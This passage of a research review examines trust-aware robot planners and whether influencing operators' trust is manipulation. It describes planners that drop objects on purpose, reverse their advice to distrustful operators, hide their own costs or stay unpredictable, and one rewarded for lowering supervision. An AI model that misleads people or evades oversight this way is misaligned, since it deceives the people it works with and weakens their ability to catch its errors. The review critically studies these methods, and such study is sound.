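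Average trust in the questionnaires did not differ significantly between the two groups, even though one group intervened less. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust more than late ones. Operators intervened more with the myopic robot at the start, but when they let it take the glass or the can early on, its success raised their trust a great deal. The linear Gaussian rule cannot represent this effect because it makes the change in trust depend only on the present level and the latest event. The planner therefore seems to have earned its points by reaching for the glass at a better moment rather than by gaining more trust overall.

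### Trust that settles with experience

The linear rule predicts the same average change for two operators with equal trust, even if one has seen the robot work once and the other a hundred times. Guo and Yang propose a rule that takes experience into account. They describe trust by a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. One parameter, here *g*, accumulates good experience and the other, *f*, accumulates failures:

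expected trust = *g* / (*g* + *f*)

Each success adds a fixed amount *u* to *g*, and each failure adds a fixed amount *v* to *f*. Some algebra gives the size of each change:

gain after a success = (1 − trust) × *u* / (*g* + *f* + *u*)

loss after a failure = trust × *v* / (*g* + *f* + *v*)

Both fractions shrink as *g* + *f* grows, so an experienced operator's trust changes less. The formulas also match Chen and colleagues' finding that people with more trust lose more after a failure and people with less trust gain more after a success.

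Guo and Yang illustrate the model with *u* = 20 and *v* = 50. An operator who begins with *g* = 30 and *f* = 20 has a trust of 0.6. If the robot fails at once, trust halves to 0.3. If it first succeeds ten times, trust rises to 0.92, and a failure then lowers it only to 0.77.

After many tasks, expected trust approaches a fixed level that depends on the robot's reliability *r*:

*ru* / (*ru* + (1 − *r*)*v*)

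With the same weights, trust settles at 0.78 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and at 0.48 for one that succeeds 70% of the time. Trust would match capability only if *u* and *v* were equal, and in Guo and Yang's data failures generally weighed more than successes. If their model is right, experience alone leaves most operators with some lasting undertrust, which a planner could correct even in people who know the machine well. This conclusion assumes that trust ratings are probabilities, though, and participants may not have meant them that way.

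Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The automatic threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model used the other 38 people's data, the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. However, to give all three models the same inputs, Guo and Yang left out operators' interventions, which are one of OPTIMo's main sources of evidence.

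The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang found one group whose trust fluctuated widely and another, whom they call disbelievers, whose trust stayed low regardless of how the drones performed. Four participants almost always reported very low trust. A planner that takes the bottles first to build trust through early successes would gain nothing by doing so with a disbeliever.

Guo and Yang's model predicts trust but does not choose actions. They suggest that a home robot could use such predictions to notice an unexpected drop in trust and start a recovery strategy. A planner like the trust-POMDP would need to track two hidden numbers per operator with the Beta rule, compared with one for the linear rule, which would make the planning problem larger.

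### Changing how much the operator sees

A machine can also affect trust through the information it displays. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a planner that varies transparency, meaning the amount and usefulness of the information the machine gives. Participants in their simulation searched 15 buildings per mission, and on average half of the buildings held gunmen. Before each search, a robot surveyed the building and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour. In light armour it took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were inside.

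At low transparency, the display showed only the robot's finding and its recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing the danger level measured by the robot's sensors. High transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

The robot was right 70% of the time, which the participants did not know. When it recommended light armour, there was a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, against 7 for heavy armour. Light armour saves time on average only if the recommendation is right more than 80% of the time. A participant who saw only the recommendations would therefore have done best to wear heavy armour everywhere. The recommendations were useful only with further evidence, such as the thermal images, that showed which of them to believe.

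Akash and colleagues modelled trust and workload as two hidden states, each either low or high. They inferred trust from whether participants accepted a recommendation, and workload from how long they took to decide. They fitted the model to data from 196 people, after excluding 25 with unusually long response times. In the fitted model, people with high trust accept a recommendation 98% of the time, and people with low trust reject it more than 99% of the time. The trust state is therefore almost the same as the decision to accept the latest recommendation. Other studies find only a loose link between people's stated trust and their behaviour, so this state may reflect compliance more than the operator's attitude.

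In most situations, high transparency was the level most likely to move people from high trust to low. Akash and colleagues explain that it helped participants spot faulty recommendations. It also tended to slow them down. The planner's reward therefore combines the time participants lose through poor armour choices with the time they take to decide, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much good choices matter relative to quick ones.

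At a weight of 0.5, the planner never chose high transparency, because it took too much time. At 0.91 and 0.95, it chose high transparency when the participant's trust was very probably high. In those cases, it counters overtrust by giving people the evidence to check a recommendation and letting them draw their own conclusions.

The planner chooses its actions with Q-MDP, which is simpler than SARSOP and assumes that the hidden states will become fully visible after the next step. This assumption makes the calculation quick, but it also means the planner never chooses a display to find out how much the participant trusts the robot. The trust-POMDP, by contrast, may have the arm reach for the can partly because the operator's response will show how much they trust it.

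Akash and colleagues then tested three versions of the planner, with weights of 0.5, 0.91 and 0.95, on two further groups of 100 and 97 people. Among the fixed displays, high transparency led to the best armour choices, and low and medium transparency led to faster decisions. All three adaptive versions fell between the fixed low- and high-transparency displays on both measures. With a weight of 0.91, for example, participants chose armour better than with a fixed medium display but took longer to decide.

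The planner did not beat the best fixed display on either measure. It lets an engineer choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but switching between fixed displays on a timetable could also achieve some compromise, and the study did not test this. The planner might have done better with different training data, because it sometimes changed transparency rapidly from one building to the next, while Akash and colleagues had fitted the model to missions with constant transparency.

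### Trust and inattention as goals

In the table-clearing task, trust matters only because it affects the points. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes trust part of the goal. It plans routes for a self-driving car whose driver can take over when the car meets a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. The car has to visit three junctions in a given order. The driver's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, must never fall to 1, and on arrival there must be at least a 50% chance that it is 6 or 7. Yu and colleagues write these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on the order of events, and compute the policy with the highest probability of meeting all of them.

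They tested the planner in a simulator with 21 drivers, who each made two different journeys. The planner's predicted chance of meeting the requirements was 84% for one journey and 73% for the other. It met them for 18 and 17 of the drivers, or 86% and 81%. Across both journeys, Yu and colleagues report a success rate of 85% for the trust-aware routes, against 77.5% for the shortest routes, and average trust of 4.60 against 4.39. The 85% does not quite match the 35 successes in 42 drives, which make 83%. They report no significance test, and with so few drives the difference could easily be due to chance.

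The drivers' trust did not always rise when they saw the car handle the same kind of incident several times, and drivers whose trust stayed low for a long time had difficulty regaining it. The more basic problem is that the requirement for high trust doesn't depend on how well the car drives. The planner chooses the roads, so it partly chooses which incidents the driver sees. A car that handled pedestrians badly might still meet the requirement by taking streets where it encountered only trucks and obstacles.

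In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) treat less supervision as a benefit. Their robot can follow the plan its supervisor expects or a lower-cost one that may look wrong to the supervisor. They assume that supervisors monitor the robot less as their trust grows, so the planner follows the expected plans while trust is low and mostly switches to the lower-cost ones once trust is high. They recruited 79 people for an experiment that measured total cost as the cost of the robot's plans plus the time participants spent monitoring. The trust-aware robot had a significantly lower total cost than one that always did what people expected. Their trust model also lets trust grow when nobody has watched the robot, since the supervisor may notice afterwards that it reached its goal. Zahedi and colleagues call complete trust acceptable only because they assume that the robot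 has a correct model of its task. If that model could be wrong, they say, the planner should allow for failures that nobody sees, and it might then stop short of complete trust. Without that correction, their objective would reward the robot for avoiding supervision that could catch its mistakes.

### Reacting to lost trust

A robot can also try to win back trust without planning several moves ahead. *Towards Efficient Collaborations with Trust-Seeking Adaptive Robots* outlines the research programme that Xu develops in the thesis on OPTIMo. It describes robots that adapt their behaviour to do the task better, reduce the supervisor's workload and seek more trust. Xu and Gregory Dudek published a later system in 2016, which Zahedi and colleagues describe as using OPTIMo's trust estimate to adjust the robot's behaviour as it works.

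A controller of this kind needs only a trust estimate and a set of responses. For instance, it could slow a drone down whenever the estimate falls and speed it up again when trust recovers. It falls between the two designs because it acts to influence trust but makes no forecast. It does not respond to an operator whose trust is low but steady, so a purely reactive robot would not take the bottles first. And if the controller only ever tries to raise trust, it will do nothing about an operator who trusts the robot too much.

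Designers also need to know which robot responses repair or preserve trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) modelled trust as a hidden state and fitted the model to the behaviour of people who worked with a delivery robot. Long explanations were most effective at repairing low trust, while denying a failure was most effective at preventing a loss of trust. The study's next step is a policy for managing trust in real time. Based on these estimates, a policy that only maximised trust or reliance would have the robot deny its failures unless the designers ruled that out.

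### Comparing the two designs

A limited search of preprints from June 2024 onwards found no study that tested both a trust-following rule and a trust-aware planner on the same task. The studies above use other baselines. Chen and colleagues compared their planner with one that ignores trust, Akash and colleagues compared theirs with fixed displays, and Yu and colleagues compared theirs with the shortest route. Zahedi and colleagues used robots that always followed one kind of plan or chose at random. *When To Seek Help* reports that a trust-aware policy for asking the supervisor for help did better than the best policy that ignores trust. These results show that trust can be worth modelling, but not whether planning changes in trust is better than simply following it.

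The table-clearing example suggests that the result of a direct comparison might depend on the order in which the robot takes the objects. Suppose a trust-following rule lets the robot take a bottle at any level of trust, the can if trust is at least 3.5 and the glass if it is at least 4.5. The robot never fails, and a success with any object raises trust as in the earlier example. The operator's trust starts at 3 and doesn't change when the operator handles an object the robot isn't allowed to take. If the robot tries the most valuable objects first, the operator handles the glass and the can, and the robot earns 3 points for the bottles. If the robot takes the bottles first, trust rises to 5.0, the robot can then take the can and the glass, and the team earns all 8 points.

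A trust-aware planner would find the better order itself, but a designer could also hard-code "bottles first" into the trust-following robot, which would then earn the same 8 points. If the robot never fails, this order is at least as good as any other in the example, whatever the operator's initial trust, if we ignore the small discount on later points. A fixed order might therefore also have matched the trust-POMDP in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but neither experiment included one.

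Planning helps more when the best order depends on the operator or when the robot sometimes fails. A fair test would need robots with different success rates, including some that deserve little trust, and a trust-following robot with a sensible fixed order. It should also measure whether operators' trust matches each robot's capability, since a planner can score higher than a trust-following robot and still leave operators with a wrong idea of what the robot can do.

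## Planners that fail on purpose, reverse their advice or mislead

Taking the bottles first raised people's trust in the arm, and the arm deserved that trust. The same kind of planner can also lower an operator's trust, or mislead a person about the machine's abilities or goals, if doing so earns more points. Researchers have reported several such planners, and much of the evidence comes from simulations.

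### Dropping bottles on purpose

After their experiments with an arm that never failed, Chen and colleagues simulated the planner with an arm that had a 90% chance of dropping the wine glass. They kept the trust dynamics and the model of operators' choices that they had fitted to their online participants. By the earlier formula, 12*p* − 9, letting this arm take the glass loses 7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the operator stops it.

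At this stage the planner could choose only the order of the objects, and it sent the arm to the glass first. Operators are most likely to intervene at the start of the task, so that is the safest time to reach for something the arm will probably drop.

Chen and colleagues then gave the arm the option to fail on purpose at any object and cut the reward for clearing a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. With these changes, the arm reaches for the can first to test the operator's trust, since a wary operator would probably stop it there but let it take a bottle.

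If the operator stops the arm at the can, the software estimates that trust is already low. The arm then goes on to the glass without failing on purpose, and the operator will probably move the glass as well. If the operator does not intervene at the can, the software estimates that trust is high. The arm then deliberately fails at the bottles and reaches for the glass last, when the operator has seen enough failures to be likely to intervene. The deliberate failures are more effective in this case because, in the fitted trust dynamics, a failure lowers trust more when trust is high.

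At the reduced bottle reward, three deliberate failures lose 0.9 points, compared with 3 at the original reward. Chen and colleagues describe the staged failures only for the reduced reward, so we don't know whether their planner would also drop bottles worth a full point each.

They compared this planner with one that tries to maximise trust instead of points. The trust-maximising planner starts with the glass instead of the can, for two reasons. Early on, the operator is likely to step in and so never sees the arm fail. If the arm does drop the glass, trust falls less while it is still low. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the points-maximising planner averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising planner −1.65. Both averages are negative because the operator sometimes lets the arm take the glass.

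The difference is statistically significant (*F*(1, 19998) = 18.04, *p* < 0.001), but with so many runs even a very small one would be. Calculated from *F*, it is about 0.06 standard deviations. The result supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that maximising trust can lower the team's score when a robot is unreliable. It is weaker evidence for the value of deliberate failure, because they did not compare the same planner with and without the option to fail. A planner without that option could still send the arm to the glass first, which might score nearly as well.

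Because the model treats trust as a single number, a dropped bottle makes the simulated operator more careful with the glass. Real operators may conclude only that the arm is bad with bottles. In that case, the staged failures would mislead them about how well the arm handles bottles without improving their judgment of how well it handles the glass.

Chen and colleagues chose failure as the signal partly because their arm, unlike a human teammate, cannot speak to warn the operator about the glass. They also assume that operators do not expect a robot to deceive them, so that trust depends mainly on how capable the robot seems. The model therefore cannot represent an operator who finds out that the arm dropped the bottles deliberately.

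Chen and colleagues report no study in which people worked with this version of the planner, and a limited search of preprints found no later experiment in which a planner chose its own failures in front of people. Experimenters have staged failures themselves. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people in a hospital bed took part in trials with robots that help with bathing and feeding. The researchers programmed errors into the later trials, such as leaving shaving cream on the leg, without telling participants beforehand. At the end, they asked participants whether they had suspected that the errors were staged, then told them the truth. A test of the trust-POMDP's staged failures could follow a similar procedure, although the experimenters in this study fixed the errors in advance rather than having software choose them in response to a participant's trust.

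The effect of a staged failure may also wear off. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and after each video they bet money on the robot or a coin toss. A failure could make the robot seem less reliable, but later successes restored its perceived reliability without any apology or explanation. This hardly matters in the table-clearing task, since the arm reaches for the glass straight after the bottles. Over a long shift with many successes, a robot would have to keep failing on purpose to keep trust low.

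### Advice for people who do the opposite

A planner's model has to include what operators do when they distrust the machine. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated two models of this behaviour. In the "disuse" model, operators who don't follow the robot's advice use their own judgement, while in the "reverse psychology" model they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

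In the simulation, an operator and a robot search 15 sites in a town. The robot enters each site first, scans it for threats and recommends whether the operator should wear heavy protective gear, which slows the search. Guo and colleagues combine injury and lost time into a single cost:

| | Threat present | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Operator wears gear | 61 | 50 |
| Operator goes without | 110 | 6 |

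By these figures, gear is worth wearing if the probability of a threat is above about 47%. Trust follows the Beta rule of Guo and Yang, with a weight of 10 for each success and 20 for each failure. Advice counts as a success if it matches what is at the site. The operator follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust.

Suppose such an operator reaches a site with a 10% chance of a threat. The average penalty there is 51.1 with gear and 16.4 without, so the right advice is to go without. An operator of the reverse-psychology kind follows this advice one time in three and otherwise puts the gear on, for an average penalty of 39.5. If the robot gives the wrong advice and recommends gear, the operator goes without it two times in three, and the average penalty falls by 11.5 points to 28.0.

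The wrong advice also lowers trust, because it is mistaken nine times out of ten. With Guo and colleagues' starting values, one failure takes trust from 0.33 to 0.29. This helps a planner that expects distrustful operators to do the opposite of what it advises, because an operator who always does the opposite is as easy to steer as one who always obeys. Guo and colleagues found that low and high trust were worth almost the same to the planner and that trust near a half was worth least. When trust is below a threshold slightly above a half, the planner reverses its advice and drives trust further down. Above the threshold, it gives sincere advice and trust tends to rise. The threshold is above a half because failures change trust faster than successes.

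Under the disuse model, reversed advice has no such benefit. An operator who ignores the robot does not do the opposite, and one who follows wrong advice makes a mistake. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, the planner therefore gives sincere advice. It also prefers high trust to low trust, because the robot's sensors are more accurate than the intelligence report the operator would otherwise rely on. When they made the planner treat the report as accurate instead, it preferred low trust, so the disuse model doesn't always give the planner a reason to build trust.

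Guo and colleagues call the reversed advice manipulative and propose a remedy, a bonus that the planner receives whenever its advice proves right. At site *k* the bonus is

80 / (1 + exp(0.5*k*))

The bonus is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the fifteenth. In the example above, sincere advice is right 90% of the time and reversed advice 10%, so at the first site the bonus favours sincere advice by about 24 points, more than the 11.5 points saved by reversing it. At the last site, the bonus is too small to matter, and the planner still reverses its advice to distrustful operators. The early bonuses are meant to raise trust enough that sincere advice is the better choice even without a bonus.

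The next table gives average results over 10,000 runs for operators who start with trust of 0.33 and a robot with accurate sensors. Rewards are negative because they add up penalties, so −711 is better than −768.

| Planner expects distrustful operators to | Operators in fact | Reward, no bonus | Final trust, no bonus | Reward with bonus | Final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do the opposite | do the opposite | −768 | 0.22 | −833 | 0.35 |
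| do the opposite | use own judgement | −809 | 0.22 | −763 | 0.35 |
| use own judgement | do the opposite | −878 | 0.48 | −877 | 0.48 |
| use own judgement | use own judgement | −711 | 0.48 | −713 | 0.48 |

When the planner is right to expect contrary operators, the bonus lowers the reward by 65 points, or about 8%, and raises final trust from 0.22 to 0.35, only just above the starting level. Sincere advice throughout would have brought trust to 0.48, so the bonus seems to have removed only some of the reversals. Even sincere advice doesn't raise trust above 0.5 here, because it is wrong about a quarter of the time (a site with a 30% chance of a threat sometimes has one) and each failure weighs twice as much as a success. For operators who start with trust of 0.67, the bonus lowers the reward only from −798 to −801 and raises final trust from 0.60 to 0.63.

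The 65 points are lost only if distrustful operators really do the opposite of what the robot recommends. If they use their own judgement instead, a planner that expects them to be contrary scores 98 points less than one that doesn't, and the bonus recovers 46 of these points. The table's scores imply that, without the bonus, planning for contrary operators scores better on average only if at least 47% of distrustful operators are contrary.

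There is little evidence that many operators would do the opposite of what a robot advises. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research on reverse psychology between people, and they tested neither of their models with human operators. Their trust model also covers only the robot's ability, not its honesty or goodwill, as they acknowledge. A simulated operator who receives wrong advice concludes that the robot is bad at detecting threats and never suspects that it is deliberately giving wrong advice. Guo and colleagues expect that reversed advice would eventually lead people to stop using the robot, but their simulation leaves this out, so it understates the harm the reversals might do.

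The bonus formula was also an arbitrary choice, and nothing in it limits how many points the team might lose. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced it with one that does:

bonus = 0.9 × *Φ*(new trust state) − *Φ*(old trust state)

The potential, *Φ*, is a number attached to each state of the operator's trust. Here it is proportional to the good experience the operator has accumulated, and 0.9 is the factor by which the planner discounts each later site. When the discounted bonuses are added up over the mission, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the potentials at the start and the end. All plans begin from the same state, so their total bonuses can differ only as far as their final potentials differ. The designer scales *Φ* so that the difference in total bonus never exceeds a chosen number of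 points, *ε*. The plan that is best with the bonus then earns at most *ε* fewer points of expected task reward than the plan that is best without it.

They tested this on the same kind of search mission, again with simulated operators who do the opposite of what the robot advises when they distrust it. At a first site with an estimated danger of 6%, the planner without a bonus reversed its advice once trust fell below about a half, as in the 2021 simulations. With *ε* at 30, it gave sincere advice over a wider range of trust, and with *ε* at 300 it did so in most cases. A limit of 300 is large, since the worst outcome at a single site is a loss of 110. The guarantee also covers only the team's loss and doesn't ensure that any particular piece of advice is sincere.

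### Bringing one plate instead of two

The operators in these simulations want the same result as the robot. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) considers a person and a robot whose goals differ. The robot knows what the person wants, but the person has to work out the robot's goal by watching it.

In their model, a trusting person assumes that the robot chooses its actions to reach its goal, not to influence anyone. Lee and See's definition of trust instead concerns whether a machine will help a person reach a goal. Someone could doubt that a robot will manage to carry the plates and still assume that it isn't acting to influence anyone.

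In Losey and Sadigh's example, a person and a robot set a table in two steps. In each step, either of them can bring up to two plates, but they can't both carry at once. Each earns a point for every plate on the table at the end and loses points for the effort of carrying. The penalty for a step is *c* times the square of the number of plates carried, so it is *c* for one plate and 4*c* for two. The person's *c* is 0.25 and the robot's is 0.2, but the person doesn't know the robot's.

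| | Robot carries | Person carries | Plates on table | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's cost | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 4 | 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 | 4 |
| Person trusts the robot | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 3 | 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8 | 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 |

If the person knows the robot's cost function, both know that carrying adds little to the robot's cost. Several divisions of the work would then be stable, and Losey and Sadigh assume the one in which the robot does all the carrying.

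If the person doesn't know the cost, the robot can hide it by bringing only one plate in the first step. A second plate earns the robot one more point and raises its cost by 3*c*, so a robot simply pursuing its goal would bring two plates if its *c* were below a third. A trusting person who sees one plate concludes that the robot's *c* is between a third and 1. If the person initially thought all values from 0 to 1.5 were equally likely, their average estimate is now two thirds, more than three times the true value. The person then carries two plates in the second step. The robot gains 0.4 points and the person loses 2. The table also has one plate fewer, and their combined reward falls from 6.4 to 4.8.

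Being suspicious doesn't always protect the person. Losey and Sadigh also analyze a fully rational person, who knows that the robot may be trying to influence them. If this person starts out considering the same wide range of possible costs, they still end up carrying two plates, and the rewards are again 2.8 and 2. If they start out fairly sure that the robot's cost is low, the robot can't change their mind by bringing one plate. It then does best by bringing two plates in each step, which gives the person 4 points. A trusting person with the same initial expectations would still carry two plates and get only 2.

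Misleading behaviour can also leave the person better off. In another simulation, a person and a robot push a table towards a goal, and each wants it to end up close to the goal with little effort of their own. A robot that planned for a trusting person first pushed the table away from the goal. The simulated person concluded that the robot put a high value on saving effort, and took over. Counting both effort and the table's distance from the goal, this robot did better than two others that always pushed towards the goal, and the person did better with it too. The person had at first greatly underestimated how much the robot valued saving effort, so the wrong pushes may partly have corrected a mistake. When the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, the wrong pushes were wasted, and the other robots sometimes did better.

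Losey and Sadigh tested a related strategy with ten volunteers aged 18 to 29, who used a keyboard to move a simulated cart and keep a pole balanced on it while a virtual robot also pushed the cart. Each person completed five trials with a robot that always helped and five with a robot that pushed the wrong way at the start of the task. The researchers wanted the second robot to get people more involved, and suggest that this could help patients relearning movements after an injury, who may do too little themselves if a machine does too much.

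Participants gave input more of the time with the second robot (*p* < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright less of the time (*p* < 0.05). On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright was 5.60 for the helpful robot and 3.45 for the second. They reported understanding both robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, *p* = 0.38). Losey and Sadigh conclude that the second robot misled people, who were as confident as before but had the wrong idea of its goal.

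That conclusion may be a little too strong. The second robot's goals were to keep the pole upright and to increase people's involvement, so participants who thought that its goal differed from theirs were partly right. Its strategy was also a fixed rule inspired by the trusting model, not the output of a planner. A pole that someone has just knocked off balance needs more attention whatever people believe about the robot's goal. Separating the effect of the disturbance from the effect of those beliefs would have required a third condition, with the same disturbance from a source that participants knew had no goal, such as simulated wind.

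### Cars that stay hard to predict

A person who meets the same robot every day may learn to anticipate its attempts to influence them. Losey later studied this problem with Sagheb, Mun and colleagues in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022). They simulated a self-driving car that tried to slow other drivers down, for example by merging in front of them. The car's planner assumed that drivers would always respond in their own best interest. Forty-five people took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass, and ten drove in a simulator. Each met the car 36 times. Participants often yielded at first, but passed more often as they learned what the car would do.

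In response, the researchers made the car less predictable. In one version, the planner earns extra reward when the driver is uncertain whether the car is trying to avoid collisions at all. They note that robots usually show their intentions, whereas this one may mislead people.

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested such methods over more encounters. Eleven people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone that sometimes gave way early and sometimes only when they were very close. Over 25 crossings, it spent significantly less time backing away from people than a drone that always gave way at the same distance. In a driving simulator, 20 people met a car 30 times in each of two settings, a highway and an intersection. The car's planner accounted for how drivers would adapt. Drivers went slower around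 it than around two comparison cars, and found it harder to predict. One comparison car had random noise added to its movements, but drivers still learned to get around it, so random behaviour alone wasn't enough.

A car that stays unpredictable can lose other people's trust. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a controller that weighs unpredictability against trust when a car merges into another driver's lane. They made keeping drivers uncertain an explicit part of the controller's objective, whereas Chen and colleagues' staged failures came from a planner that only maximised points.

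The software estimates what the other driver expects of the car as a number *φ*, from 0 if the driver expects the car to push in to 1 if they expect it to give way. It then calculates the driver's uncertainty, *H*, which is 1 if the driver thinks both equally likely and 0 if they are sure either way. The planner tries to keep the following costs low:

influence cost = 0.8(1 − *H*)² + 0.2*φ*²

trust cost = 0.9*H*² + 0.1(1 − *φ*)²

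combined cost = *β* × influence cost + (1 − *β*) × trust cost

If a driver has no idea what the car will do (*φ* = 0.5), the influence cost is 0.05 and the trust cost about 0.9. If a driver is 90% sure that the car will give way, the influence cost is 0.39 and the trust cost 0.20. *β* determines which cost counts. At *β* = 1 the planner favours plans that leave drivers unsure what the car will do, and at *β* = 0 it favours plans that are easy to read. In this formula, "trust" means that the driver can predict the car. Whatever the value of *β*, the planner also rules out any plan whose estimated cost in collision risk and failed merging exceeds a limit.

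Mun and colleagues compared three versions with 30 people in a driving simulator. The predictable version kept *β* at 0 and the unpredictable version kept it at 1. The adaptive version set *β* to 1 when fewer than three of its last five merges had succeeded or *φ* was above 0.7, and to 0 otherwise. Each person drove through 20 merges with each version, in varying order, and then rated it from 1 to 7, including on whether they trusted the car to behave safely.

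| Version | Median trust | Median comfort | Median unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Drivers made the most progress in their lane against the predictable car, and their progress increased as they learned that it would give way. They made significantly less progress against the adaptive car (*p* < 0.01), where their progress did not differ measurably from that against the unpredictable car (*p* = 0.811). Drivers trusted the adaptive car significantly more than the unpredictable one (*p* = 0.0128, threshold 0.0167 after correction for multiple comparisons).

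Mun and colleagues conclude that the adaptive car keeps its influence while preserving trust. Drivers did trust it more than the unpredictable car, but their median trust rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale and two points lower than for the predictable car. They also felt as uneasy with it as with the unpredictable car. It is less clear how much this matters, since a driver may not need to trust a passing car very much.

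Mun and colleagues tested a simpler alternative, a car that always pushes in and makes this obvious, only in simulation. Drivers gave way to it no more than to the predictable car that yields. Their lane progress averaged 1,963 with the car that pushes in and 1,958 with the one that yields, against 1,534 with the unpredictable car. The researchers take this to mean that influence depends on how predictable a car is, not on what drivers expect it to do.

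But the result follows largely from the simulated drivers' rules. These drivers become cautious when they are uncertain and aggressive when they have been fairly certain for several steps, even if they are certain that the car will push in. A real driver who is sure that a car won't give way might well yield to avoid a crash. If so, an openly assertive car could merge without keeping other drivers uncertain.

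Mun and colleagues also ran the adaptive version on a real electric vehicle, which merged ahead of a human-driven vehicle in ten repeated encounters. The human driver consistently yielded. This shows that the software runs fast enough for a real car, but the test had no comparison version, so it doesn't show that unpredictability made the driver yield.

The drivers in these studies share the road with the car but can't take over its controls, stop it or decide how much it does alone, so their trust can't lead them to rely on it as an operator would. Their interests also conflict with the car's, since they lose progress each time it merges successfully. An operator who finds a machine unpredictable can intervene, so an arm that behaves unpredictably at the wine glass might lead to more interventions. That would help the team if the arm is clumsy but hurt it if the arm is good.

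## When influencing an operator's trust counts as manipulation

Researchers use different words for what these planners do. Guo and colleagues call reversed advice "manipulative", and Losey and Sadigh write that a robot that brings one plate may be manipulating the person into carrying the second. Chen and colleagues describe an arm that drops bottles on purpose as modulating or calibrating trust. Whether an action counts as manipulation depends partly on what manipulation means, and philosophers disagree about that.

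Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. For example, a robot persuades an operator by displaying its true failure rate, and coerces them by locking them out of the controls under threat of injury. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) explains that much influence is neither persuasion nor coercion, and that not all of this remaining influence is manipulation.

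### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". They had targeted advertising and ride-hailing apps in mind, but the definition can apply to robots too. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it, or if it keeps them from becoming aware by undermining assumptions they can usually rely on. Suppose a manager threatens to fire staff who won't work late, but has no authority to fire them. The staff know she is influencing them, but they are wrong about how.

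An influence can be open even if the person doesn't understand all the psychology behind it. Smokers who see graphic health warnings on cigarette packets can work out that a health authority wants to discourage them from smoking by informing and disgusting them. Susser and colleagues would call the warnings hidden influence if it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce them, hoping that smokers would drink instead.

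Influence can be manipulative even when it leads to a better decision. Imagine that you love martinis but agree that you shouldn't spend the evening drinking. If friends openly parade fine martinis in front of you and you give in, they have tempted you without manipulating you, because you knew what they were doing. Suppose instead that other friends, knowing you worry about your weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you stay sober as a result. Susser and colleagues hold that these friends have manipulated you. You made the better decision by your own standards, but you followed a plan that you didn't know existed.

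The influence must also be intended to be hidden, and it must affect the person's decision. Since such effects can be hard to establish, Susser and colleagues also describe manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A planner that drops bottles only in simulation has manipulated nobody, but installing it in a real kitchen could be a manipulative practice.

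A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation more narrowly, as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. In *Online Manipulation*, hiddenness is the only necessary condition, and exploiting a weakness is a means of hiding the influence. The difference matters for the dropped bottle because an operator who takes the drop for an accident shows no weakness of judgement, since robots that drop bottles nearly always do so by accident.

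### Trickery and pressure

A common objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that people often manipulate each other openly. The target of nagging, peer pressure or a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in either couldn't resist, which makes it coercion, or simply acted on bad reasons. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation, with guilt trips as the classic exception.

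Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, an attempt to give someone a faulty mental state. In Noggle's 1996 version, a belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention is faulty if a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Some writers, including Noggle in 1996, judge what is faulty by what the influencer thinks, while others judge it by the facts. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential one but rejects it.

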